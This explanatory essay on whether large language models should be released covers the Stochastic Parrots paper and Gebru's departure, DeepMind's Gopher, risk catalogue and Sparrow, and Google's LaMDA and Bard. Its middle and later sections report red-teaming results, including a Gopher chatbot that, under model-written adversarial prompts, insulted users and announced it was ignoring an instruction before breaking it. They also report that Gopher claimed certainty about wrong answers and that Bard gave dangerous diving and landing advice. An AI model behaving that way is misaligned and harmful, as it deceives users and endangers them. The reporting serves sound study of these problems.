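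"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a very large dataset can fail to represent everybody, because each stage of collection favours people who already dominate public discussion. GPT-2's text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters can narrow the range further. For one of its largest models, Google used a dataset that left out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, mostly to do with sex. This filter removes pornography, but also pages where gay people use such words about themselves. And because retraining is expensive, a model may go on using old language after a social movement has changed how people talk, a problem the paper calls "value-lock".

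A language model learns from the form of sentences and never from what they refer to, so "Stochastic Parrots" describes it as stitching words together by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) People assume that fluent text is somebody's attempt to communicate, so they supply the missing meaning and may trust a statement that nobody meant. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The paper predicts that such errors will be even harder to notice in longer fluent passages.

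*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also makes a separate environmental argument. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That estimate covers an automated search for a good model design. The same researchers put a single training run of BERT at 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The paper also argues that it is unfair for people to bear the environmental harm of models that don't serve them, which does not depend on either number. Its example is the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, while nobody was training comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

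### What the paper recommends

Most of the recommendations concern what researchers should do before they build anything:

- Estimate the financial and environmental costs first, and count efficiency as well as accuracy when judging a model.
- Budget for documentation, and collect only as much data as that budget can cover.
- Identify the people a model could harm, including people who will never use it, and involve them early.
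- Hold a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.
- Put less effort into topping league tables and more into finding out how models achieve their scores.

"Stochastic Parrots" does not call for a ban on release. It comes closest in its conclusion, which calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". A bright line is usually one that nobody may cross, but the rest of the sentence makes the work conditional on developers understanding its effects well enough to block foreseeable harm.

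A critic needs several more premises to conclude from this that a model should not be released. One is that the harm comes from release and not from training. That is true of stereotypes and misplaced trust, but the carbon from training is emitted before a company decides whether to release the model. The critic also has to show that labels, filters or hidden watermarks would not reduce the harm enough ("Stochastic Parrots" raises watermarking as a possibility). Finally, like any argument against release, the critic's argument needs reasons to think that the remaining risk is too great to impose and that withholding one model would achieve something.

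A shorter argument against release relies on a rule that nobody may release a model whose training data they cannot describe. That rule would have kept GPT-3 off the market, but it would have allowed a small, well-documented model that wrote convincing phishing emails.

### Gebru's departure

Google objected to the paper while it was still a draft. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract it by the 27th. Jeff Dean, who headed the division, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but the authors had given it one day and then submitted the draft to a conference without waiting for comments. He said reviewers had found that the paper ignored newer research on making models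 more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru then demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact comments, and said that otherwise she would leave and work on an end date. Google accepted what Dean called "her decision to resign".

Gebru says Google fired her. In an email to colleagues, which Platformer also published, she wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Nobody would tell her who had objected, and her manager could only read her a confidential document. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response, and that Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm the retraction. Google cut off her account while she was on holiday, and she learned from her direct reports that she had lost her job.

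The two versions are closer than they look. Gebru did set conditions, and Alabama Public Radio reports that she would talk to her manager about "a last date" if Google refused them. But an offer to discuss leaving later is not an immediate resignation. Google also reportedly objected that her email, which told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", a reason it would not have needed if it had accepted a resignation.

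Dean's complaint about short notice is specific, and the published accounts do not settle it. His complaint about missing research is weaker. The draft cited 128 works, and MIT Technology Review, which obtained a copy, found that it mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Gaps in a literature review are an ordinary reason to revise a paper. Bender said she was open to adding references, and the conference accepted the paper.

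Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think her departure from Google was only about the paper, and she described two years of "constant fighting" over how the company treated women and Black employees. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had called the affair "unprecedented research censorship" in a petition. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into what had happened. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru noted that he had apologised for how things turned out and not for what the company had done to her.

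### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell continued to lead the team and publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Fortune (2021) reported that Google locked her out of its network in January 2021, and the company fired her on 19 February. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

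The dispute bears on who should decide about release, because a company that judges the safety of its own models depends on employees who are free to report that a model is unsafe. It does not show whether the paper was right. Bender expected the affair to have a chilling effect on researchers inside Google. Gebru wanted companies to continue ethics research, but she thought it would achieve little without legal protection for whistleblowers, outside oversight and many more independent researchers. When Google was later cautious with its own chatbots, it had recently removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team.

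### Criticisms of the paper

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of the paper and urged people to read it. He objected mainly to the question in its title, whether language models can be too big, because he thought size was not the problem. He argued that a small model can learn racist language from bad data just as a large one can, and that some very large models need less computation than smaller ones. He feared that people would conclude that small models were safe.

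Gebru replied that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg answered that the paper had shown only that a large dataset does not guarantee diversity or quality, not that a large dataset is bad.

He is right about stereotypes, but he goes too far when he writes that none of the paper's concerns is about size. Documentation costs money, so any data added beyond what the budget covers goes unexamined. Bender and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers extracted personal information from language models and found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones.

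Goldberg also thought the paper politically one-sided. He read it as demanding models that reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, when many uses need a model of language as people actually use it. A model trained on text without slurs cannot recognise one in a comment it is supposed to flag. A novelist or a historian of political speech may need offensive language too. Readers who replied under his post pointed out that the passages he objected to only describe what may follow if somebody publishes a model's biased text. One added that a model can exaggerate the patterns in its data, and that web text is already a skewed sample of language. So even someone who wants a model of language as people use it has reason to worry about one trained on uncurated web text. Goldberg added a note accepting that, if the authors meant only to advise users, most of the disagreement disappears.

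Other critics complained that "Stochastic Parrots" listed harms and passed over benefits. The paper did discuss one benefit at some length, better automatic captions for deaf people, and replied that larger models were not the only way to get them. It also asked researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but it did not attempt that comparison, which anyone deciding whether to release a particular model has to make. Dean's point about mitigation also has some merit, because if developers can remove most of a model's bias after training, the raw data is a weaker guide to the finished product. The authors answered that the tools for measuring bias are unreliable and test only for the kinds of prejudice their makers thought of.

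### Which premises have lasted

The claim that language models do not understand language has held up worst, at least as a prediction of what they would be able to do. This part of the argument rests on an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, who had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. In 2026 language models prove new theorems and write long working programs.

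Defenders of the term "stochastic parrot" can answer that today's systems are no longer pure language models. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses the same point against them, objecting that people still apply the term to today's models although it described early text predictors. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests, itself critical of AI, now prefers "stochastic flocks" for systems of several cooperating agents. Mitchell's *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) defends a narrower claim, that it is a mistake to infer intelligence from fluency alone. That claim is sound, but it leaves open whether a model might show intelligence in other ways. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, blames the long quarrel on people using one slogan for several different claims, some of them already refuted.

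Whether language models understand what they write matters less to the question of release than the heated debate suggests. A model that understands nothing is dangerous mainly because people believe its mistakes. Critics who accept that models can reason lose that argument against release, but they can argue instead that a model able to reason about chemistry or computer security is more useful to criminals.

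The premise about trust has held up better. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that relying on AI tools encourages people to accept the tools' output without enough scrutiny. Greater accuracy does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches half of the errors, so the user believes ten false answers. A better model gets only two wrong, but the user stops checking and believes both. That is fewer false answers per 100, but a user who now asks ten times as many questions ends up believing 20 false answers instead of ten.

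Documentation is still a problem because datasets have grown and, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers have commercial incentives to keep important information to themselves. But "Stochastic Parrots" was too pessimistic about describing a dataset after it has been built, since it cites researchers who searched GPT-2's data and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites. Software can count items in a dataset too large for anyone to read, provided that the developer shares the data and somebody knows what to look for.

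The environmental premise now bears more directly on release than it did in 2021. Bender and colleagues noted that running a model might eventually take far more energy than training it, and opening a model to more users adds to that energy use. Gebru still raises environmental objections, and Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports her view that AI data centres do devastating environmental damage and are not really necessary. Dean's reply about efficiency is incomplete, because total energy use is the energy per answer multiplied by the number of answers. If a model becomes ten times as efficient and people use it a hundred times as much, it consumes ten times the energy.

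## Gopher: published but not released

A year after Gebru left Google, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described the model in great detail but did not let the public use it. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), published on 8 December, introduced three papers: a study of Gopher, a catalogue of the risks of language models, and a more efficient design for such models.

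### What DeepMind published and what it kept

Gopher was one of the strongest language models in existence when DeepMind withheld it. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind trained Gopher and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on the same mixture of web pages, books, news and computer code. Gopher beat the best published results from other language models on 100 of the 124 tests where such results existed. It got 60.0% of exam questions in 57 subjects right, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and about 90% for human experts. Forecasters surveyed in September 2021 had not expected such a score until some time between June 2022 and June 2023.

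The more efficient design was RETRO, which looks up related passages in a database of two trillion word fragments as it writes. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) found that it performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of texts with 25 times fewer parameters. A developer can also inspect the passages to see where an answer came from. RETRO complicates the case for keeping models private, because the cost of training had been the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. According to Rae and colleagues, RETRO needed less than a tenth of the computation to reach GPT-3's level.

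DeepMind published a paper about Gopher but gave outsiders no way to use the model. In the model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose and behaviour, Rae and colleagues name DeepMind's researchers as the main users and add, "We will not make this model available publicly." DeepMind also withheld the training data and the software that had cleaned it. It did publish much of its method, including the number of layers, the mix of sources, the thresholds for discarding repetitive pages, and technical mistakes that other laboratories could now avoid. If Leahy was right that publishing the GPT-3 paper caused the damage, keeping Gopher's weights private prevented little damage of the same kind.

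DeepMind did not explain the decision. The model card gives no reason, and in the announcement the company promised only to "remain cautious and thoughtful". (The news site ForkLog reported that it was still unknown whether DeepMind would release Gopher, but the model card had already settled that.) In the card, DeepMind warns against building applications on Gopher without more work on safety and fairness. That would be a sensible reason to keep the model private, but DeepMind did not give it as one. The company was still interested in the field, since Kahn (2021) reported in Fortune that it meant to play a larger role in language AI. The case therefore shows that a company can withhold a leading model, but not that DeepMind did so because it accepted the argument against release.

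### Toxic text

To test whether larger models are more abusive, Rae and colleagues took about 10,000 sentence openings from the web, some of them toxic, and had their models continue each one 25 times. Perspective API, a widely used automatic classifier, scored the continuations for rudeness and disrespect. When the opening was toxic, larger models produced more toxic continuations than smaller ones, although the effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. Without an opening, models of all sizes produced little toxic text, slightly less than their training data contained.

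Larger models matched the user's prompt more closely. This matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because a user who wants abusive text can write an abusive prompt.

DeepMind then turned Gopher into a chatbot by placing a written description of a polite and respectful assistant before each conversation. With this prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size, and it mostly fell slightly. But the instruction gave little protection against an attacker. In a parallel experiment, DeepMind used Gopher itself to write hostile questions for the chatbot, which responded by insulting the user and reciting discriminatory jokes from its training data. Sometimes it announced that it was ignoring an instruction before breaking it. These failures had not shown up in the average score on ordinary toxic prompts.

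Larger models were also better at recognising abuse. After seeing 20 labelled examples, Gopher could rank a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, while the smaller models performed at or below chance. Classifiers trained for the job did much better. DeepMind had removed sexually explicit pages from the training data but left racist and abusive text in, partly because a model needs to have seen abuse to recognise it. DeepMind also feared, as "Stochastic Parrots" had warned, that filtering would remove harmless writing by and about minorities.

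### Bias and the limits of size

The bias tests looked for patterns that no single answer reveals. There is nothing wrong with a sentence about a female nurse, but there is with a model that makes nearly all its nurses women. Rae and colleagues ran four such tests:

- They measured how likely gendered words were after phrases such as "The carpenter was a". Bias did not consistently rise or fall with size, and changing "was" to "is" altered the result.
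- They checked whether the models could work out whom a pronoun referred to. Larger models did better overall, but they still did much worse when the right answer went against a stereotype about men's and women's jobs.
- They had the models continue sentences about people of different races, religions, countries and occupations, and a classifier scored how positive the results were. Some groups got noticeably more negative text, with no clear trend by size.
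- They measured how well the models predicted tweets in African American English and in English more typical of white Americans. Every model did worse on the former. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap remained.

The results are hard to turn into a standard for release. If one small verb can change a bias score, a developer's choice of wording can decide whether its model passes a test. It is also unclear what a perfect score would mean. Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" when writing about Syria, and Rae and colleagues note that forcing it to write as cheerfully about Syria as about other countries might erase the history of the war.

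They also compared Gopher with the best of its smaller siblings on 152 tasks. It improved by more than 25% on 79 of them and by less on 57, but on 16 it did no better or did worse. Knowledge of medicine, science and the humanities gained a great deal from size. Mathematics, logic and common sense gained much less. On high-school mathematics Gopher scored 23.7%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would give. Rae and colleagues thought that size alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of reasoning. (Language models now prove new theorems, so the weakness was not permanent, though that does not show that size alone cured it.)

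The fact-checking results were more worrying, because larger models became better at telling true claims from false ones but not at telling false claims from those they had too little information to judge. In conversation, Gopher named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open, got a famous equation wrong, and then replied that it had no uncertainty about its answers. A developer who relied on size to reduce false statements would have got a model with more factual knowledge that was no better at recognizing when it lacked information.

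### Twenty-one risks

The second paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), sorts 21 risks of running language models into six areas and labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated".

| Area | Risks | Labelled "observed" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 4 | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
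| Information hazards | 3 | 1 | The chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data |
| Misinformation | 3 | 3 | A chatbot tells someone with symptoms of an aneurysm that he is probably hungover |
| Malicious uses | 4 | 0 | A swindler has a model pose as a relative and ask for money towards a birthday present |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | 1 | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
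| Automation, access and environment | 4 | 2 | A program imitates an author closely enough to take her readers without infringing her copyright |

The examples of GPT-3 and Lee Luda are real, and the others are hypothetical. Weidinger and colleagues still described all four malicious uses as only "anticipated", nearly three years after OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear of them. They knew of Porr's article on Hacker News, but wanted more evidence on when disinformation of this kind would become a significant concern.

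The evidence does not always support the word "observed". The study applies it to the risk that a model will lead users to do something unethical or illegal, but the evidence is that GPT-3 did badly on tests of ethical judgement, and no user in the example had done anything wrong. Half of the catalogue is forecast, and some of the other half is inferred from laboratory tests. That is reasonable for a document meant to help people look ahead, but it would be a mistake to read it as a record of 11 kinds of harm that had already happened.

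Weidinger and colleagues left out benefits, the harms of training, and dangers that depended on abilities they thought were several years away. They also warned that reducing one risk can increase another. For example, methods that make a model less toxic can make it worse at handling text by or about minorities. They suggested limited release as one measure, along with regulation, better data and changes to product design. They came closest to a rule about release when they wrote that a model is not safe to deploy if its developer has not done enough about harmful language in the training data. They did not define "enough", saying that it depends on the use and that the people affected should help to decide. A developer can use the catalogue to decide what to check before release, but not to show that release is wrong, because it lists risks without estimating their size or weighing them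 against benefits.

### Does DeepMind's reasoning support withholding?

Rae and colleagues argue that developers can deal with many harms better after pre-training, through fine-tuning, monitoring, guidelines for particular uses, and controlled or staged release. They give three reasons. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so developers can correct later safeguards much faster. The right behaviour also depends on the use, since a chatbot should not insult anyone but a translation program must translate insults accurately. Finally, a developer may want the same model to write answers and judge them, which requires a model that can recognise bad ones. They make exceptions for leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages, which they would address during pre-training.

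A developer can use this argument to decide where to put safeguards, but not to judge when they are good enough. It is a reason to withhold the raw model until somebody has added them. It also counts against publishing the weights, because people who download a model can leave the safeguards out. But it is compatible with a hosted service, and its emphasis on quick correction favours one if real users find faults that paid testers miss. Rae and colleagues concede that their claim needs testing case by case. Where safeguards added later fail, the fault remains until the developer trains a new model.

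They also argue that safety research needs large models. People who supervise advanced AI will have to explain what they want in subtle cases and understand the system's explanations. In one proposed method, called debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer so that a human judge can spot errors he would have missed alone. Researchers can't test this method with a model that cannot follow an argument.

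That is a good reason to build Gopher, but not to release it to the public. It also does not justify keeping Gopher inside DeepMind, since safety researchers elsewhere need capable models just as much. Together, the two arguments fit best with access for outside researchers and closely monitored products. Rae and colleagues did not rule out products, and they accepted a share of the responsibility for making any application of Gopher safe.

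### Sparrow

Only a written prompt controlled how Gopher's chatbot behaved. ForkLog reported that Jack Rae, one of Gopher's developers, said problems such as stereotypes and misinformation would need "additional training procedures", for example human feedback. In September 2022 DeepMind published an attempt at such training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

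DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Paid raters chose the best of several possible replies, much as OpenAI's raters had done with GPT-3. In a separate task, each rater tried to get Sparrow to break one assigned rule, then judged whether it had. DeepMind used the choices to train a model that predicts which replies people prefer, and the judgements to train another that predicts whether a conversation breaks a given rule. It then trained Sparrow to score well on both models.

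The two predictors also helped to choose each answer. Sparrow drafted eight replies, four from memory and four using results from Google Search, and showed the user the one with the highest score:

score = eʳ / (eʳ + eᵃ) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the predicted preference for the reply, a is the average preference score, and each p is the predicted probability that the reply obeys one of the n rules. The formula penalizes a likely violation of one rule only mildly. Suppose that all 23 rules count, and that a reply is certain to obey 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of obeying the last. The second factor is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. The reply therefore loses only about 18% of its score, and it can still outscore a reply that breaks no rules but that people would like less.

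The raters got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations, a much lower rate than for the versions that had only a prompt. That is progress, but the rate is for a single conversation with a paid rater. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a persistent user would need nine attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The average also includes areas where the training did not help, namely stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was because Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support bad answers, and because they had too little training data on these rules. They had deliberately collected less of it to protect the raters' well-being. Another experiment showed that the rules were necessary, because a version that DeepMind trained only to give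 replies people preferred broke them more often.

When Sparrow offered evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The raters did not check whether the source was reliable, so this figure does not measure how many answers were true. DeepMind's researchers separately checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone looking for mistakes could easily find some.

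The training made bias worse. On a scale where 0 means no preference for stereotypes and 1 means always choosing them, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test with pronouns. On questions that gave too little information for an answer, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the trained model was less willing to say that it did not know. The rules could not prevent this, since each applied to a single conversation. A chatbot can obey a rule against saying that women make bad scientists and still hardly ever mention a woman when asked about great scientists.

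Glaese and colleagues announced no plan for a release, even a limited one. They wrote that the rules required "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", and that users and affected groups should have more say in them. Raters looking for any kind of harm had already found at least 19 conversations with problems that no specific rule covered. DeepMind published 200 rated conversations, half with Sparrow and half with an earlier version. Outsiders could therefore read the chatbot's answers but could not question it.

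### The objection that withholding prevents outside study

Researchers outside DeepMind could not check its findings on Gopher or look for problems it had missed. They could not retrain the model either, since DeepMind withheld the data and few could have afforded the computing power. Weidinger and colleagues observed that only a few research groups and application developers had access to large models, so few people could assess the risks or work on them early. They also blamed limited access for the shortage of research on how people behave with powerful chatbots, one of their six areas of risk.

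The catalogue by Weidinger and colleagues shows the value of outside study. Much of its evidence on stereotypes, leaked data and false statements comes from tests of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's BERT, which people outside the companies that built them could use. DeepMind benefited from those studies but kept Gopher private. If every developer had done the same, Weidinger and colleagues would have had far fewer observed risks to report.

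One defence of publishing Gopher's results without releasing the model is that an unreleased model needs less outside scrutiny, because the public is not exposed to it. People outside the company cannot use it for fraud, for example. DeepMind also published far more about the model's faults than it had to, and other researchers could apply the same tests to models they did have. Weidinger and colleagues conclude from the lack of access that most of the responsibility for finding and reducing the risks falls on the developers.

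This is a strong reply as long as the model stays inside the company. It becomes weaker once the company uses the model, or what it learned from it, in a product, because outsiders then start testing the product at the same time as the public starts using it. Google changed course and released a chatbot in 2023. A company can also give selected outsiders access without releasing the model to the public. An arrangement like OpenAI's partnerships for GPT-2 would have answered much of the objection at little risk.

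## LaMDA and Bard: Google waits, then releases

DeepMind never said why it withheld Gopher. Its sister company Google had withheld a chatbot almost two years earlier and cited safety as a reason. In March 2023, Google released a chatbot despite objections from some of its testers. The biggest change between the two decisions was OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT.

### Meena

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. Because earlier chatbots often contradicted themselves or fell back on replies like "I don't know", Google had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. MIT Technology Review reported that Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for Mitsuku, a prize-winning rival.

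Neither measure assesses harm. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that Google might publish the trained model in the coming months, but it never did. MIT Technology Review wrote that the caution was probably a good thing, and mentioned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its launch on Twitter in 2016.

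Daniel Adiwardana, one of the two people who signed the cautious announcement, is better known as Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who had started Meena as a side project. He wanted people to use it, and the Meena team asked for at least a limited release like GPT-2's, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal story on Fox Business. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

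### How LaMDA chose its answers

Google developed Meena into LaMDA, whose largest version had 137 billion parameters. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) describes how Google had tried to make the model safe.

Google's researchers began with a list of things that LaMDA should never do, such as encourage self-harm, write sexually explicit text, give medical or financial advice, or spread conspiracy theories. People then held about 8,000 conversations with it. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke it into breaking the rules. Three raters judged each reply, and Google fine-tuned LaMDA on their judgments. LaMDA could then both write a reply and estimate how likely a rater was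 to find it unsafe.

When a user typed something, the system worked in this order:

1. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies.
2. It estimated the safety of each and threw out any that fell below a threshold.
3. It ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the estimated probability that raters would describe the reply in that way.

LaMDA filtered out replies it rated as unsafe before ranking the rest by quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous reply had a total quality score of 4.2 and a dull but harmless one had 3.4. LaMDA would pick the harmless reply because the filter had already removed the dangerous one. In DeepMind's later Sparrow, a reply's appeal could outweigh a probable rule violation. LaMDA's filter did not allow that trade-off, but it worked only when the model detected the danger. If LaMDA rated the dangerous reply as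 safe, the ranking would choose it for being more interesting.

To make LaMDA's answers more accurate, Google gave it a calculator, a translator and a search system, and trained it to check its drafts. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró. It ran two searches, found nothing to support the claim, and instead told the user that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

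| Version | Safe replies | Factual replies that a known source supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-training only | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 137 billion, pre-training only | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 billion, full LaMDA | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 137 billion, trained for quality and safety but without lookups | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, full LaMDA | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's safety far more than increasing its size did. The smallest model with full fine-tuning was safer than the largest without it, and the human judgements used in fine-tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. How well the model's factual claims were supported depended more on its size and on looking up information.

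The safety test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people were trying to provoke unsafe replies. The share of replies that broke a safety rule fell from 12% to 4.8%. More than a quarter of factual replies had no known source. In one of the paper's sample conversations, LaMDA correctly replies that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but then adds that he brought back rocks from it.

### What the safety score missed

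Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged several gaps in their work. Most of their testers found common faults but missed rare ones, which may be the most severe. A single score covered every rule, so an obscenity counted as much as instructions for self-harm. The people who held and judged the conversations were all in the United States, people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, and the rules reflected American norms. LaMDA's rules, like Sparrow's, could not be used to detect bias that appears only across many replies.

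The score also left out harm that builds up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues expected people to attribute a personality to LaMDA even when they knew it was a machine. The researchers named manipulation of users and deliberate misuse as subjects for later research, and called their work a recipe from which Google might eventually make a finished product.

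In January 2022, Google's executives had a documented reason to hesitate, but no written standard for when LaMDA would be ready for release. The closest thing to one was a comparison with people answering the same prompts. LaMDA still trailed them on both safety and factual support, though nobody had said it must catch up before the public could use it.

### The argument inside Google

By then De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had pushed hardest for release, had left Google. Shazeer, who had joined De Freitas on the project, was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. The two men had told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise the way people searched the internet. They had asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, then to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later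 to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives did not approve the demonstration.

According to Fox Business, Google said publicly that it waited because a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day, and because it had to be more thoughtful than a start-up. Current and former employees added that executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. The dispute that ended with the departures of Gebru and Mitchell had already made language models an awkward subject at Google.

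Pichai personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

Safety concerns are hard to separate from reputational ones in this account. Nemade is the only named source for the reason executives gave, and he can speak only about Meena. Three people with knowledge of the process also said, in an article that Communications Today reprinted, that Google had considered Meena too risky, but "too risky" could mean risky for users or for Google. A harmful reply from a Google product would have hurt both the user and the brand, so either concern would have given an executive reason to refuse a release.

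Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and published his conversations with it in 2022. Google rejected the claim and fired him for breaking its rules on employment and data security. Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. His is the only account of this. Although he worked at Google, Lemoine had formed the kind of attachment that Thoppilan and colleagues expected of users, which the safety score could not measure.

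### AI Test Kitchen

At that conference, Google did announce AI Test Kitchen, an app that let outsiders try LaMDA under tight restrictions. Quartz reported that after tests with thousands of employees, Google would invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. By August the company had widened the plan. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) explains that members of the public could ask for access, starting with small groups in the United States.

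Google (2022) offered three demonstrations of LaMDA. The first let a user name a place and explore it in imagination. The second broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third tested whether LaMDA could stay on a subject by having it talk about dogs, "and only dogs", according to Google's post, as quoted in ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator*. Google also filtered the replies automatically, and it acknowledged that its red team, whose job was to make the system fail, had found further harmful outputs that were subtle.

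AI Test Kitchen was hosted access at its most restrictive. OpenAI had used its control of the servers to choose which businesses could build on GPT-3, and Google used the same kind of control to limit what members of the public could talk about. This probably did reduce harm, since a conversation about dogs offers few opportunities for fraud, but it also limited what Google could learn. Thoppilan and colleagues had wanted a larger and more diverse group of testers to look for rare failures. AI Test Kitchen supplied more people but steered them away from most of the subjects where such failures were likely to appear. Its invitation system also excluded people who might have tried to make the model fail in their spare time.

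### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google at first publicly defended its caution, and Gizmodo reported that an executive had called for "conservatism". Within weeks the company was reportedly treating ChatGPT as a "code red". It set up a fast track for reviewing AI products and planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, which draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees, describes a lower bar for offering experimental tools to small groups and new measures of qualities such as fairness.

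Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard was based partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work. In a promotional video, it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. The mistake was minor, but it was the kind that LaMDA's lookups were meant to catch. The people who approved the advertisement also missed it, even though false statements were the product's main risk.

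Before the March launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Insurance Journal's version of the story (2023) adds that Bard regularly gave one tester advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and gave another scuba diving advice that would probably have caused serious injury or death. About 7,000 employees saw a message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

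Google's researchers had written rules for LaMDA that forbade advice about health and safety, including how dangerous an activity is. A chatbot that followed these rules would not have given diving instructions. It is unclear whether Bard had the same rules and broke them or Google had relaxed them.

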